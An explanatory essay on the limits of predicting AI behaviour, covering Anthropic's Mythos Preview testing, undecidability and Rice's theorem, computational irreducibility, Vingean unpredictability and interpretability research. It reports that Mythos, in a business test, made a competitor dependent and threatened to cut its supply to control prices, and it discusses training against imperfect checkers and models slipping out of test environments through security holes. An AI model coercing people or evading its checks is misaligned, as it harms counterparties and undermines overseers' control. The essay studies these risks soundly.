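# Why the makers of a powerful AI system cannot fully predict what it will do

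## What is switched on, and what its makers know beforehand

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It takes in a passage, computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next, picks one, adds it to the passage and starts again. This loop can answer questions in a chat window or, with access to a computer's command line, write software, run it, read the error messages and try again. Before paying to train a new model, the companies that build the most capable ones, including OpenAI and Anthropic, can forecast fairly closely how well it will predict text. They have a much poorer idea of which skills it will have and how it will tend to behave, and almost no idea what it will do on a particular day.

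### How a model is made

The program is a long chain of multiplications and additions containing billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. These start out random, so the program's output is gibberish. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, engineers feed a very large body of text through the chain. At each position, the program computes probabilities for the next token. An automatic procedure compares these with the token that actually came next, then shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have made that token more likely. No person chooses these changes. OpenAI describes the result as a compressor of text or, equivalently, a predictor, and says the techniques applied afterwards mostly harness what pretraining has produced.

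Post-training comes next. Engineers train the model further on examples of good answers, or they use reinforcement learning, in which they set it tasks, score the results and reinforce whatever led to high scores. This training partly shapes how the model responds to people and partly draws out skills that pretraining left latent, which people in the field call elicitation. The company then runs evaluations to test what the model can do and what it tends to do. Staff use the model inside the company before the company releases it to everyone or to a selected group.

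In practice the stages overlap, and there is no single moment when a model is switched on. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes how this went for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company announced on 7 April 2026 as its most capable model to that date. Anthropic took "snapshots" of the model at various points in training and ran some tests on a version without safeguards. Early signs in training pointed to very strong general abilities. Anthropic was worried that the model might damage its internal systems, so for the first time it held a 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before opening an early version to staff at large. The model passed, and internal use began on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. In April Anthropic offered access to organisations that maintain important software, for defensive security work only, and did not put the model on general sale.

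The model was active throughout training and testing. During pretraining its predictions were harmless, because they were only compared with the real text. In later training and in testing, a model's outputs have effects, if only in a staged setting. Axios' *The wildest things Anthropic's Mythos pulled off in testing* (2026) describes an internal test in which Mythos ran a business, turned a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer, and then threatened to cut off the supply to control prices. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that the most worrying conduct came after the 24-hour review, when staff were using the model under monitoring, and that nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions. By the time partners first used Mythos Preview in April, it had been in use inside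 Anthropic since February. It therefore matters whether a claim about testing refers to the time before release or before first use.

### Four objects of prediction

Suppose a company plans to build a model that finds flaws in software. Someone who asks what the model will do could be asking about any of four things, which its makers learn at different times. The first is its loss, the average error of its next-token predictions on text it did not train on. The second is its capability, or what it can do under the best conditions anyone has found for it, for example whether it can find a flaw in a web browser and write the attack that exploits it. The third is its disposition, or what it tends to do given what it can do, for example whether it will keep to the program it was told to inspect. The fourth is a particular action on a particular occasion, such as which flaw it will report tonight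 and which commands it will use to find it.

| | Before training | After training and testing | After release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loss | A forecast, often close | A measurement | The same measurement, as long as the model stays the same |
| Capability | A guess from the trend | What testers have managed to bring out | More, as users find better ways of working with it |
| Disposition | An intention | Estimated rates in staged settings and staff use | Estimated rates in real use, where someone keeps logs |
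| Particular action | Unknown | Unknown until the run | Unknown until the run |

Loss is the average of −log p over the whole test text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that was always certain and always right would score 0. OpenAI reports a loss on its internal codebase of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 (the basis of the original ChatGPT), about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a later model whose results on open mathematical problems it calls groundbreaking. If the logarithms are natural, the geometric mean of the probability given to the right token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the later model. On this scale, the difference between a chatbot and a program that settles questions mathematicians had long thought about is only ten percentage points. Developers can forecast the loss of a large training run from curves, known as scaling laws,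 fitted to smaller runs.

A developer cannot tell from a model's loss which skills it will have. OpenAI's post says it was "not at all clear a priori" that abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics would appear at the losses where they did. The post predicts further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but adds, "I don't know what those capabilities will be". A model's abilities can also improve while its loss stays the same. Letting it reason step by step in writing, for example, greatly increases what it can do.

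Anthropic learned through testing that Mythos Preview could discover unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and exploit them without human help. It had not trained the model on security tasks, according to the article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*; the skill came with training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. The connection makes sense in hindsight, since understanding code well enough to write it helps in understanding how it breaks. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that they were most worried by the model's ability to turn flaws into working pieces of an attack and then join the pieces into a complete one. Epoch AI, a research institute, compared the claims about the model with about fifteen public cybersecurity benchmarks. It treats finding a flaw and exploiting it as two capabilities,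 because an attacker needs both, and it judged the model a major advance in exploitation.

This was only partly a surprise. The UK government's AI Security Institute also measured a step up, but hacking scores were already rising fast. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks. A forecaster extending that trend would have correctly predicted that the next model would be better at hacking, but would not have known whether it would be fit for general sale.

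Developers therefore have to test for what they can't forecast, and testing is hard to do well. They don't always know at first what their most advanced systems can do (Pillay, 2024, *AI Models Are Getting Smarter. New Tests Are Racing to Catch Up*). Marius Hobbhahn, who directs the testing organisation Apollo Research, told Pillay that designing good evaluations is "astonishingly hard". Testers want to measure the underlying ability, but a score on multiple-choice questions is only a proxy for it.

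Testing what a model can do does not establish what it will tend to do. When the AI Security Institute watched Mythos Preview carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks, it had explicitly directed the model to do so and had given it network access. That result does not establish how often the model would attack a network without being asked. Anthropic rates Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had trained (the closest in behaviour to what its makers intended) by essentially all available measures, but warns that its rare misaligned actions can be very concerning because the model is so capable. A low rate of bad behaviour is harder to establish than a high one, and before training the makers have only their intentions to go on.

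The makers don't know in advance which particular action the model will take. They don't know what code a partner will give it, and the program usually picks its tokens partly at random, so the same request can lead to a different run. If Anthropic could list in advance the flaws that the model would find, its partners could use the list instead of the model. Not knowing which flaw comes next is acceptable if the makers have good reason to think that the model won't attack somebody else's server, but it becomes dangerous if they don't know the model's disposition either.

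### Choosing the rules, or choosing a procedure

Programmers wrote software for finding flaws in code long before language models existed. A typical rule would print a warning if a program copied a user's input into a fixed block of memory without checking the input's length. When such a scanner flags line 40, its author can point to the rule responsible, and when it misses a flaw, she can see which rule is missing. A few hundred rules will interact in ways she did not foresee, but she chose each of them.

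The makers of a trained model choose the layout of its arithmetic, the mix of training data, the procedure that adjusts its parameters, and the target for that procedure. None of the code they write mentions unchecked input. Whatever detects unchecked input in the finished model is spread across billions of parameters, so if the model flags line 40, its makers have to investigate why, much as an outsider would, though with far better access.

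The question of how much this difference matters is older than the technology. In the 1840s the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer designed by Charles Babbage. She wrote that the engine had no pretensions to originate anything and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". She meant that a person has to know how to give the orders, but she still expected people to learn things from the engine. In the same notes she observed that it could solve a formula nobody had ever worked out, and she thought that some results might be unattainable in practice any other way. Later readers were wrong to take her words as a guarantee against surprises.

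Turing (1950) answered a variant of Lovelace's claim, that a machine can never take us by surprise. He wrote that machines surprised him "with great frequency", largely because he did his calculations in a hurry and got them wrong. More seriously, he argued that a person can have a fact in mind without having all its consequences in mind. Turing had also written a small program for the computer at Manchester, using only 1,000 units of storage, which replied to one sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the answer to an untried number. Turing could have worked out the answers himself because he had the program, but the challenge was for people who could see only the inputs and outputs. His remark about learning machines applies to the maker as well. He wrote that the teacher of such a machine will often be "very largely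 ignorant of quite what is going on inside", while still able to some extent to predict what the pupil does. A maker may therefore have some ability to predict a system while understanding little of how it works, and the reverse is also possible.

By 1959, Arthur Samuel of IBM had programmed a computer to learn checkers. He gave it the rules, a sense of direction, and a redundant and incomplete list of features that might matter in the game, without specifying how much each feature counted or whether it was good or bad. Samuel reported that after eight or ten hours of machine play, the computer could play better than the person who had written the program.

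Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who wrote *Cybernetics*, found this alarming. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) granted that people may be able to understand any machine they build "sooner or later", but he worried about how long that would take. If understanding takes longer than the machine takes to act, criticism comes too late to change anything, like a driver's reaction after the car has hit the wall. An off switch helps only if the operator knows when to use it. Wiener also argued that programming like that used for checkers takes away from the designer "an effective understanding of many of the stages" by which the machine reaches its conclusions.

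Samuel, who wrote the program, rejected this in *Science* that September. He argued that a machine is not a genie and that, barring the odd malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). Any intentions it seems to have, he said, are the programmer's own or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. Samuel (1981) still called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified".

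Samuel was right about where behaviour comes from, and his point also holds for Mythos Preview, whose parameters come entirely from data and a procedure that people chose. But people can put something into a program without knowing what they have put in. Samuel gave his own program rules and a way of learning, and it became a stronger player than he was. He could still read the learned weights one by one and know which feature each applied to, because he had drawn up the list of features himself. The makers of language models lack this advantage, because the training procedure determines the features too. The two decades of harmless computing that Samuel could look back on in 1981 are therefore weak evidence about trained models.

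Lovelace and Samuel were mostly talking about where a machine's behaviour originates, Turing about consequences that nobody has worked out, Wiener about time. "Nobody knows what it will do" now covers at least five claims, any of which could be true while another is false:

- No method can predict some behaviour short of running the system, and nobody can predict the particular moves of an agent more capable than themselves.
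- Makers understand less of a system's inner workings as the system grows.
- Larger models have abilities that extrapolation from smaller ones would have missed.
- Makers cannot state in advance a criterion of success that a system could not satisfy in some way they never wanted.
- Tests before use miss part of what matters in use.

The argument for catastrophe draws on these and on the further claim that the first real use of a sufficiently capable system is also its first real test, and that a bad enough failure would leave nobody able to try again.

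## Limits of prediction in principle

Some people who say that nobody knows what an AI system will do mean that nobody could know, however long they studied it. The arguments for this have little in common. Undecidability is a theorem about computer programs, while computational irreducibility is a conjecture that came from experiments with very small programs. Vingean unpredictability starts from the experience of losing to a better player, and the claim that some outcomes cannot even be listed comes from people who study evolution. Each argument needs to be stated exactly because popular versions usually overstate it.

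### Undecidability

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can take the text of any program and an input for it and always determine correctly whether the run will ever stop. Computer scientists call this task the halting problem.

If a checker could always tell whether a program will stop on a given input, a programmer could use it to write a contrary program. This program takes the text of any program, uses the checker to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text, and then does the opposite. If the checker's output is "stops", the contrary program loops forever, and if the output is "never stops", it stops at once. When the contrary program is given its own text, the checker's output is therefore wrong either way, so no such checker can exist. Running a program and waiting doesn't solve the problem, because a program that has run for a year may still stop tomorrow.

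In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to almost any question about what a program does. Rice's theorem covers any property that depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. No checker can correctly decide for every program whether it has such a property.

No checker can tell for every program whether it prints the password for some input. Given any program T and input I, one can write a new program that runs T on I, throws away the result, and then prints the password. The new program prints the password exactly when T stops on I, so a checker for password-printing would also settle whether T stops on I. Turing showed that nothing can do that for every T and I. The same construction works for other properties if the printing step is replaced with a program that has the property, or with one that lacks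 it if a program that never answers counts as having it.

The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as whether a machine's description has at most 100 states, which anyone can check by counting (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*). But safety depends on what a program does.

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies this reasoning to a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than any person. The proof assumes a function, Harm(R, D), that returns "true" exactly when program R, running on input D, will harm humans. It then constructs a program, HaltHarm, that runs an arbitrary machine on an arbitrary input and then calls a routine that harms humans. HaltHarm does harm if and only if the machine inside it halts, so a working Harm function would solve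 the halting problem.

So far this is Rice's theorem with harm as the property, and it applies to spreadsheets as much as to superintelligence. To draw a conclusion about superintelligence in particular, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that such a system must be able to simulate a universal Turing machine (a computer that can run any program) and that its input can be as complex as the state of the world. They conclude that no algorithm can always contain such a system, meaning block its harmful runs and allow the rest.

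They are more cautious about what this means in practice. They write that, at best, people would have to accept an error rate that can be made as small as desired but never zero. They also note that people run billions of programs today without proof that a phone application won't set off a nuclear war, yet are confident that it won't.

Within weeks, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge (CSER) published a reply, *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). It points out that a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is entirely predictable, despite Rice's theorem. The theorem rules out any single method that works for all programs, but engineers study particular ones. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. CSER also responds to the assumption about universal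 machines, saying that engineers could build an AI so that it doesn't run arbitrary subroutines.

This reply is right about the logic. CSER also says that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort. The history of the Busy Beaver, a mathematical game, gives some reason to doubt that claim.

A Turing machine is a minimal computer with a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a table of instructions. A machine with five states and two symbols has a table of only ten entries. The problem is to find which of these machines, when started on a blank tape, runs longest before stopping. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found one that stops after 47,176,870 steps, which a modern computer can run easily. It was harder to prove that no other five-state machine runs longer and then stops. In 1990 Allen Brady, who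 had solved the four-state case, predicted that nobody would ever prove it.

An online collaboration, most of whose members had no academic post, completed the proof in 2024. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes how the proof sorts 181,385,789 machines into those that stop and those that never do, with software checking every step. General methods dealt with all but 13 machines, which needed individual proofs. One of the 13 behaves chaotically for more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps before it enters an endless loop. At a billion steps a second, it would take about 10^35 years to reach the loop.

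The collaborators found these machines by going through all the possible tables, without anyone having designed them to be difficult, and a training procedure also finds its program by searching. But hard cases are rare among the five-state machines, at 13 in 181 million, or about one in 14 million. How rare they are among trained networks is unknown, since training doesn't pick programs at random. Size alone doesn't determine how hard a program is to analyse, and a payroll program with a million lines may be easier to analyse than a table with ten entries.

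The analysis may have reached its limit at six states. One six-state machine, called Antihydra, is equivalent to a small arithmetic puzzle that starts with the number 8 and repeatedly applies a rule. An even number n becomes 3n/2, and an odd n becomes (3n − 1)/2. The machine stops only if odd numbers at some point outnumber even ones by more than two to one. Blanchard and colleagues estimate the probability that this ever happens as a decimal point followed by more than 224 million zeros. They have no proof that it won't, and they expect one to be very hard to find. A forecast can be very good without a proof, and anyone who had to bet would bet that the machine never stops, though Blanchard and colleagues warn that poor probabilistic models have given wrong predictions with high confidence about other machines.

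Turing's and Rice's theorems apply to machines with unlimited memory and time, which real AI systems don't have. *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) observes that a deterministic language model reading inputs of bounded length is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a finite number of possible states. A computer could in principle answer any yes-or-no question about such a machine by checking every possibility. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about feed-forward networks, which always finish their calculation. If the input has L bits, a checker can go through all 2^L inputs and judge each output.

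This helps little, because 2^L is so large. A passage of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can take 10^5,000 forms, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

Methods cleverer than trying every possible input don't remove the problem in general. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied a simplified transformer (the network design behind most language models) that reads a text and either accepts or rejects it. They asked whether an algorithm can determine if there is any text the transformer would accept. With idealised arithmetic, no algorithm can do this for every such transformer. With numbers of fixed width, as on a real chip, the question becomes decidable but "NEXPTIME-hard", which implies that no algorithm solves every case in time that grows only as a power of the problem's size. This is again a worst-case result,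 and some networks will be much easier to analyse.

People also rarely use a language model on its own any more. Schuurmans showed that Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google model, can simulate a universal Turing machine when given an external memory to read and write, with no change to its parameters. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) shows that a later Google model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, can do the same without separate memory if it keeps writing and rereading its own output without limit. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) applies the point to agents, models that software connects to a computer so that they can write and run code. According to the paper, this connection makes the system "virtually unbounded" and its safety impossible to certify after the fact.

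CSER's suggestion that builders could avoid arbitrary subroutines was reasonable in 2021, but running whatever code the task seems to need is now a large part of what customers pay for. Still, the word "virtually" matters in that claim, because real memory is finite. Melo and colleagues also note that a counter that stops the agent after a fixed number of steps makes the questions decidable again, though no easier to answer in practice.

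Gumbau Mezquita has a different reply to the argument from finiteness. He concedes that a checker can in principle decide whether one fixed finite system is safe. But a system that rewrites itself becomes a different finite system, and a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 rules out any algorithm that could certify a property across all finite systems. He also uses Rice's theorem to argue that no algorithm can decide, for every system, whether it will stay safe after its next rewrite. Both results, however, concern algorithms that must work for all systems. A builder who permits only rewrites that come with a proof of safety doesn't need to judge every possible successor, but has to reject safe rewrites that nobody can prove safe.

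Engineers normally deal with undecidability by using a checker that rejects every program it cannot prove safe. Such a checker turns away some harmless programs but never passes a harmful one, and Rice's theorem doesn't rule it out. CSER mentions an operating system that researchers have verified as correct. Alfonseca and colleagues object that formal verification works only for restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains, while people want superintelligence to tackle problems like epidemics and poverty. They are right that the restriction is severe, but it doesn't make verification impossible. A more immediate obstacle for the makers of a language model is that their program came out of training, and nobody understands its inner workings well enough to prove it safe.

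### Computational irreducibility and chaos

Some programs have a shortcut that gives their result without running them. A program that adds the whole numbers from 1 to a million takes a million steps, but the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the answer, 500,000,500,000, in three operations. The physicist Stephen Wolfram argued in *A New Kind of Science* (2002) that many programs have no such shortcut, so the only way to learn what they do is to carry out the steps. He called this computational irreducibility.

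Wolfram's best-known example is Rule 30, which colours a grid of cells black or white, one row at a time. A cell is black if exactly one of two things is true of the row above: the cell to the upper left is black, or at least one of the cells directly above and to the upper right is black. If the first row has a single black cell, the first five rows are 1, 111, 11001, 1101111 and 110010001, with 1 for black and 0 for white. The digits down the middle begin 1, 1, 0, 1, 1. Wolfram found no repeating pattern in them and no way to get the millionth digit without working through the rows before it. He offered this as a principle with many supporting cases, but he had not proved that Rule 30 has no shortcut.

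Even for Rule 30, though, some predictions are easy. The rule adds a black cell at each end of the pattern at every step, so after a million steps the pattern will be exactly 2,000,001 cells wide. This can be proved without simulation. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) cites a more general finding by Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld, who built simpler models that reproduced the large-scale behaviour of computationally irreducible processes without the fine detail. A process may therefore be irreducible in its details and still allow a shortcut for predicting its large-scale behaviour.

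For a language model, irreducibility would mean that nobody can work out its exact answer to a question with much less arithmetic than the model uses. This is probably true but often harmless, because the makers can run a copy of the model on the question, with the same random choices, and read the answer before anyone acts on it. However, learning its answers to the billions of questions that people have not yet asked would take a great deal of computation.

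Rehearsal is also less useful for an agent. When an agent sends a command to a server, the reply becomes part of the agent's next input, so the run depends partly on a machine the makers don't control. A rehearsal on a copy of the server is no longer a reliable guide once the two servers reply differently.

How much such a difference matters depends on whether the system is chaotic, meaning that tiny differences at the start grow until they dominate the result. A standard example takes a number x between 0 and 1, replaces it with 4x(1 − x), and repeats. An error in the tenth decimal place roughly doubles at each step, so the forecast is useless after thirty-odd steps. Perfect information would remove this problem, but because of irreducibility the forecaster would still have to work through every step.

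Language models seem to have some of this sensitivity. Computers round numbers, so adding the same three numbers in a different order can change the last digit. On chips that do many sums at once, the order can vary between runs. *Indeterminism in Large Language Models* attributes some of the models' unpredictability to this low-level noise, which the networks' chaotic dynamics amplify. If two candidate tokens have almost equal probabilities, a small rounding difference can change which one the program picks, and the model then generates the rest of its output from a different text.

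Individual runs of a model are chaotic, but two transcripts can differ in nearly every word and still reach the same conclusion. Weather is chaotic too, and no meteorologist can say whether it will rain in Madrid on a given day next July, yet everybody knows that July there will be hotter than January. A model's disposition resembles climate in this respect, because it is how often something happens across many runs. People can estimate that frequency despite the chaos in each run if they have enough runs under conditions close enough to real use.

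### Vingean unpredictability

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, found that he could not write convincingly about characters much cleverer than himself. In a 1993 essay, he wrote that writers like him met "an opaque wall across the future". Later writers named a narrower idea after him, which is that a person cannot predict the particular actions of an agent more capable than herself, even if she knows its goal, but may be able to predict that it will achieve the goal.

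Chess gives this numbers. The Elo system assigns ratings to players from their past results. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, A's expected score per game, with a win counting 1 and a draw ½, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

Each 400-point difference in rating multiplies the ratio of the players' expected scores by ten. Suppose a grandmaster rated 2,800 plays a strong club player rated 2,000. The exponent is −800/400 = −2, so the grandmaster's expected score is E = 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 0.99. Over a hundred games, the grandmaster should score about 99 points.

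Before a game against a grandmaster rated 2,800, a club player can be almost certain that he will lose, but he is very unlikely to predict all her moves. Suppose he can guess each one correctly half the time, and the game lasts forty moves. If the guesses are independent, his chance of getting every one right is about one in a trillion. If he could reliably predict her moves, he could play them himself and would be as strong as she is.

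Yampolskiy turned this last observation into a proof about superintelligence. Written out, it runs:

1. A superintelligence is a system smarter than any person.
2. Suppose that some person can accurately predict its decisions.
3. Whoever can predict a system's decisions can make the same decisions.
4. Whoever can make the same decisions is as smart as the system.
5. Some person is therefore as smart as the superintelligence, which contradicts (1), so the supposition in (2) is false.

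Step 4 is the weakest part of Yampolskiy's argument. A person who runs a copy of the system can predict its decision and then make the same one, but this doesn't make her as smart as the system. The step holds only if he means prediction by unaided thought, and engineers seldom predict anything complicated that way. A system can also outperform people because it is faster and still be predictable. A pocket calculator beats everybody at long division, yet any patient person can predict every digit it will show.

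The supposition in (2) also has to cover all the decisions. If the club player blunders and leaves exactly one move that gives checkmate, he knows what the grandmaster will play next. Even on a generous reading, the proof rules out only a person who foresees every decision in every situation. Yampolskiy's own statement of the result is that nobody can predict specific actions "precisely and consistently".

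The proof does not rule out predicting outcomes. Step 3 would be false if the proof were about results instead of decisions, because knowing that the grandmaster will win does not enable the club player to win. Yampolskiy agrees, writing that the developers of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, didn't know which moves it would make but could predict that it would try to win. He also accepts that statistical prediction can do better than chance.

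It is also still possible to predict that a system will not take certain actions. If the software around a chess program rejects illegal moves, the program will never move a rook diagonally, and people can know this without being good at chess. Most of what people want from a safe system is this kind of prediction. They want to know that it will not access certain files or contact certain machines, and they don't need a full list of what it will do instead.

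Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability will "forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility". That follows only if safety requires foreseeing each step the system takes, which he does not prove. He himself quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, two researchers on the theory of advanced AI, who think people may be able to predict the consequences of running a smarter agent by inspecting its design.

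The chess example is comforting partly because the player's goal is already known. The Elo formula's prediction that the grandmaster will score 0.99 holds only if she is trying to win. If somebody has paid her to lose, the formula still predicts 0.99, and it is wrong. A trained model's goal is itself uncertain, and if that goal is bad, the worst case is that the model predictably achieves it.

In chess everybody knows all the legal moves, but outside a board game a more capable agent may know of moves that nobody else has thought of. Yampolskiy adopts the term "strong cognitive uncontainability" for an agent that can win using options that its opponents could not invent and would not recognise as winning if they saw them. One argument for expecting this is that nobody in the tenth century could have anticipated what people in the twentieth could do, though the two groups were biologically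 the same. Defenders of prediction reply that some domains are understood well enough to rule some outcomes out, so that even a very intelligent chemist will not turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents.

Computer security is more like the tenth-century case than the chemist's. The prediction that a model will stay inside its test environment depends on the environment having no security holes, and Claude Mythos Preview found holes that the makers of operating systems and browsers had missed in their products.

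An agent can be generally less competent than its makers and still surprise them, because it searches possibilities that people handle badly.

### Outcomes that nobody can list

A chess player who can't predict the next move can still list the legal ones. Roli, Succi and Kauffman (2026), in *Artificial intelligence*, distinguish this ordinary unpredictability from what they call being "unprestatable". A process is unprestatable if nobody can list the possibilities in advance, because the set of possibilities itself changes in ways nobody can predict. Their main examples of unprestatable processes are the evolution of life and human art.

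Failing to think of an outcome is different from not knowing its odds. Someone who throws a bent die doesn't know the chance of each face, but she knows there are six faces, and six hundred throws will give her a good estimate. Some dinosaurs had feathers long before any of their descendants could fly. An observer at the time might have listed warmth and display as possible uses. If she had not thought of flight, she could not have given it a probability, and counting feathered animals would not have added it to her list. She could have set aside some probability for "something else" to account for uses she hadn't listed, but that would not have told her what to prepare for.

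Roli and colleagues maintain that current AI systems are to some extent unpredictable, but that their possible behaviors can be stated in advance. This is easy to defend for a language model's outputs. The model builds its answers from a fixed vocabulary of tokens, so a short program could in principle print every possible answer of up to 1,000 tokens, although doing so would take an impractical amount of time and paper.

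However, the list contains texts, and a prediction must describe what those texts do. In a test in which Mythos Preview ran a business, it threatened to cut off a dependent customer. Nobody could have found that behavior by scanning strings of tokens without first thinking of its description. Somebody could have thought of it, because people have long used the same tactic. In that respect the test supports Roli and colleagues, since the surprising behavior was one that people already knew how to describe.

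The argument that a system's outcomes cannot all be listed in advance is stronger when its products change what other people can do. If a model writes a new kind of software and a million people find uses for it, the outcome depends on human invention, which Roli and colleagues call unprestatable. Even if everything the model could do on its own were listed, the outcomes of its use might still be impossible to list. This was also true of the printing press, and it is a reason to keep watching a system after release instead of relying on a list of hazards written beforehand.

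### Which limits bind an engineer

Rice's theorem alone is no reason for a company to refuse a model access to its servers, because the company has to judge only that model, not every possible program. The company still can't prove that the model is safe, because there are too many possible inputs and trained networks are hard to reason about. Better methods could make that reasoning easier. Irreducibility and chaos keep engineers from predicting exactly what the model will write, but the engineers don't need such a prediction.

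Worst cases matter more when something is searching for them. To explain undecidability, Melo and colleagues describe an adversarial model that contains the code of its own checker, runs it, and then does the opposite of the verdict. Nobody is likely to build that by accident. But if engineers test a model with an imperfect checker, train it further whenever it fails, and stop when it passes, they have searched for a program that the checker approves. That program could be safe, or it could be unsafe in a way the checker misses. Hard cases are rare among machines that nobody selected, but this model was selected, so that rarity offers no protection. A checker that rejects whatever it can't prove safe is therefore more useful than one that is merely right most of the time.

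Engineers who build a system to be better than they are at something cannot fully predict what it will do at that task, a limit called Vingean unpredictability. They can accept not knowing its next move, or which flaws Mythos Preview will find, if they know what the system is aiming at and what it cannot do. The programmers of a chess computer know both because they wrote its goal and its legal moves into the code, but the makers of a language model wrote no such goal into it.

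## How makers understand less of a system as it grows

Nobody wrote a goal into a language model, so its makers might look for one inside it. They can print out every parameter and record every number the model computes while producing an answer, but they mostly can't tell what those numbers do. Some makers expect to understand even less as their systems grow.

### What opacity is

Philosophers of science met this problem in computer simulations long before ChatGPT. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process opaque to a person at a given time if she does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant" elements, roughly the steps that bear on whether she should believe the result. It is essentially opaque if human nature makes it impossible for her ever to know them all. A 2,000-line program is opaque to a new employee on Monday, but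 by Friday she may have read it. A weather simulation that performs a billion billion additions is essentially opaque to her, because at one addition a second she could check only about two and a half billion in eighty years.

By this definition a language model is essentially opaque, but so is the payroll run of a large enough company, which nobody finds mysterious. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects that Humphreys never settles what an element is. A scientist can know all the elements of a weather simulation if they are large steps, such as the state of the simulated weather at noon, but if they are single additions, it isn't clear that she needs to know each one. Beisbart proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it hard to know and understand why its outcomes arise. By this standard a language model is opaque and payroll is not, since a programmer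 can explain any payroll deduction.

Beisbart's definition of opacity suits trained models better because it allows for degrees, and because research can reduce this kind of opacity even if the amount of arithmetic stays the same. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg's example of a computer that follows every molecule in a glass of water. It would produce a mountain of tape, but nobody could recognise turbulence or temperature in it without already having those concepts. The makers of a language model likewise have a record of its calculations and are looking for the concepts they need to understand it.

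Makers use the model even though they don't fully understand it. Zittrain (2019) named this practice in *Intellectual Debt*. People take on intellectual debt when they accept answers that seem consistently right without trying to find out what theory might explain them. This can be worthwhile, and later research can supply the missing theory.

Companies may be slow to pay for research into how their AI systems could cause harm. In *The Foreseeability Paradox*, Rane argues that the parties best able to foresee harmful behaviour by AI systems, given time and resources, currently have the least incentive to do so. If a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, she writes, even its creators are unlikely to know exactly what went wrong. Their ignorance comes partly from the technology and partly from a lack of funded research.

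### The mechanism in the weights

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that when a model summarises a financial document, its makers have no precise idea why it chooses one word over another. He compared training a model to growing a plant, where the gardener picks the species and the trellis but not the position of each leaf. Interpretability researchers try to work out how a model produces its outputs after it has been trained.

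Researchers began by studying single neurons, the units of a network, each of which produces one number. In image models, some neurons responded to cars or to wheels, and the car detector used the activity of wheel detectors in an earlier layer. In language models, most neurons responded to a mix of unrelated words and ideas. Amodei attributes this to superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them.

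Researchers separate the concepts by training a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to copy the first network's internal numbers. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) explains that the copy has to pass through a much wider layer in which only a few units can be active at once. Each unit, called a feature, tends to stand for one recognisable thing. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for genres of music that express discontent. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, in which case the 30 million are at most 3% of the total.

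A feature that is active whenever a text mentions Paris may still play no part in the model's answers about Paris. To test whether a component affects an answer, researchers run the model on a sentence about where the Eiffel Tower is, store the numbers from that component, and paste them into a run on a sentence about the Colosseum. If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, the component matters. Researchers have used interventions like this to trace a few complete chains, called circuits. When a Claude model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activates a feature for Texas, which combines with "capital" to lead to Austin. Amodei expects a model to contain millions of such circuits, and by April 2025 researchers had found a small number, by hand.

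The largest recent advance is a tool that Anthropic's researchers call the Jacobian lens. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start from the list of numbers that a model holds at each token and updates layer by layer. They measured how a small change to this list at a middle layer would alter the final list, at that token and at later ones, and averaged the result over 1,000 passages. In symbols, for layer ℓ,

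J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t,

where h is the list and t and t′ are positions in the text. Multiplying a middle-layer list by this table, and then applying the model's usual last step, gives a ranking of words that the model is disposed to produce, now or later.

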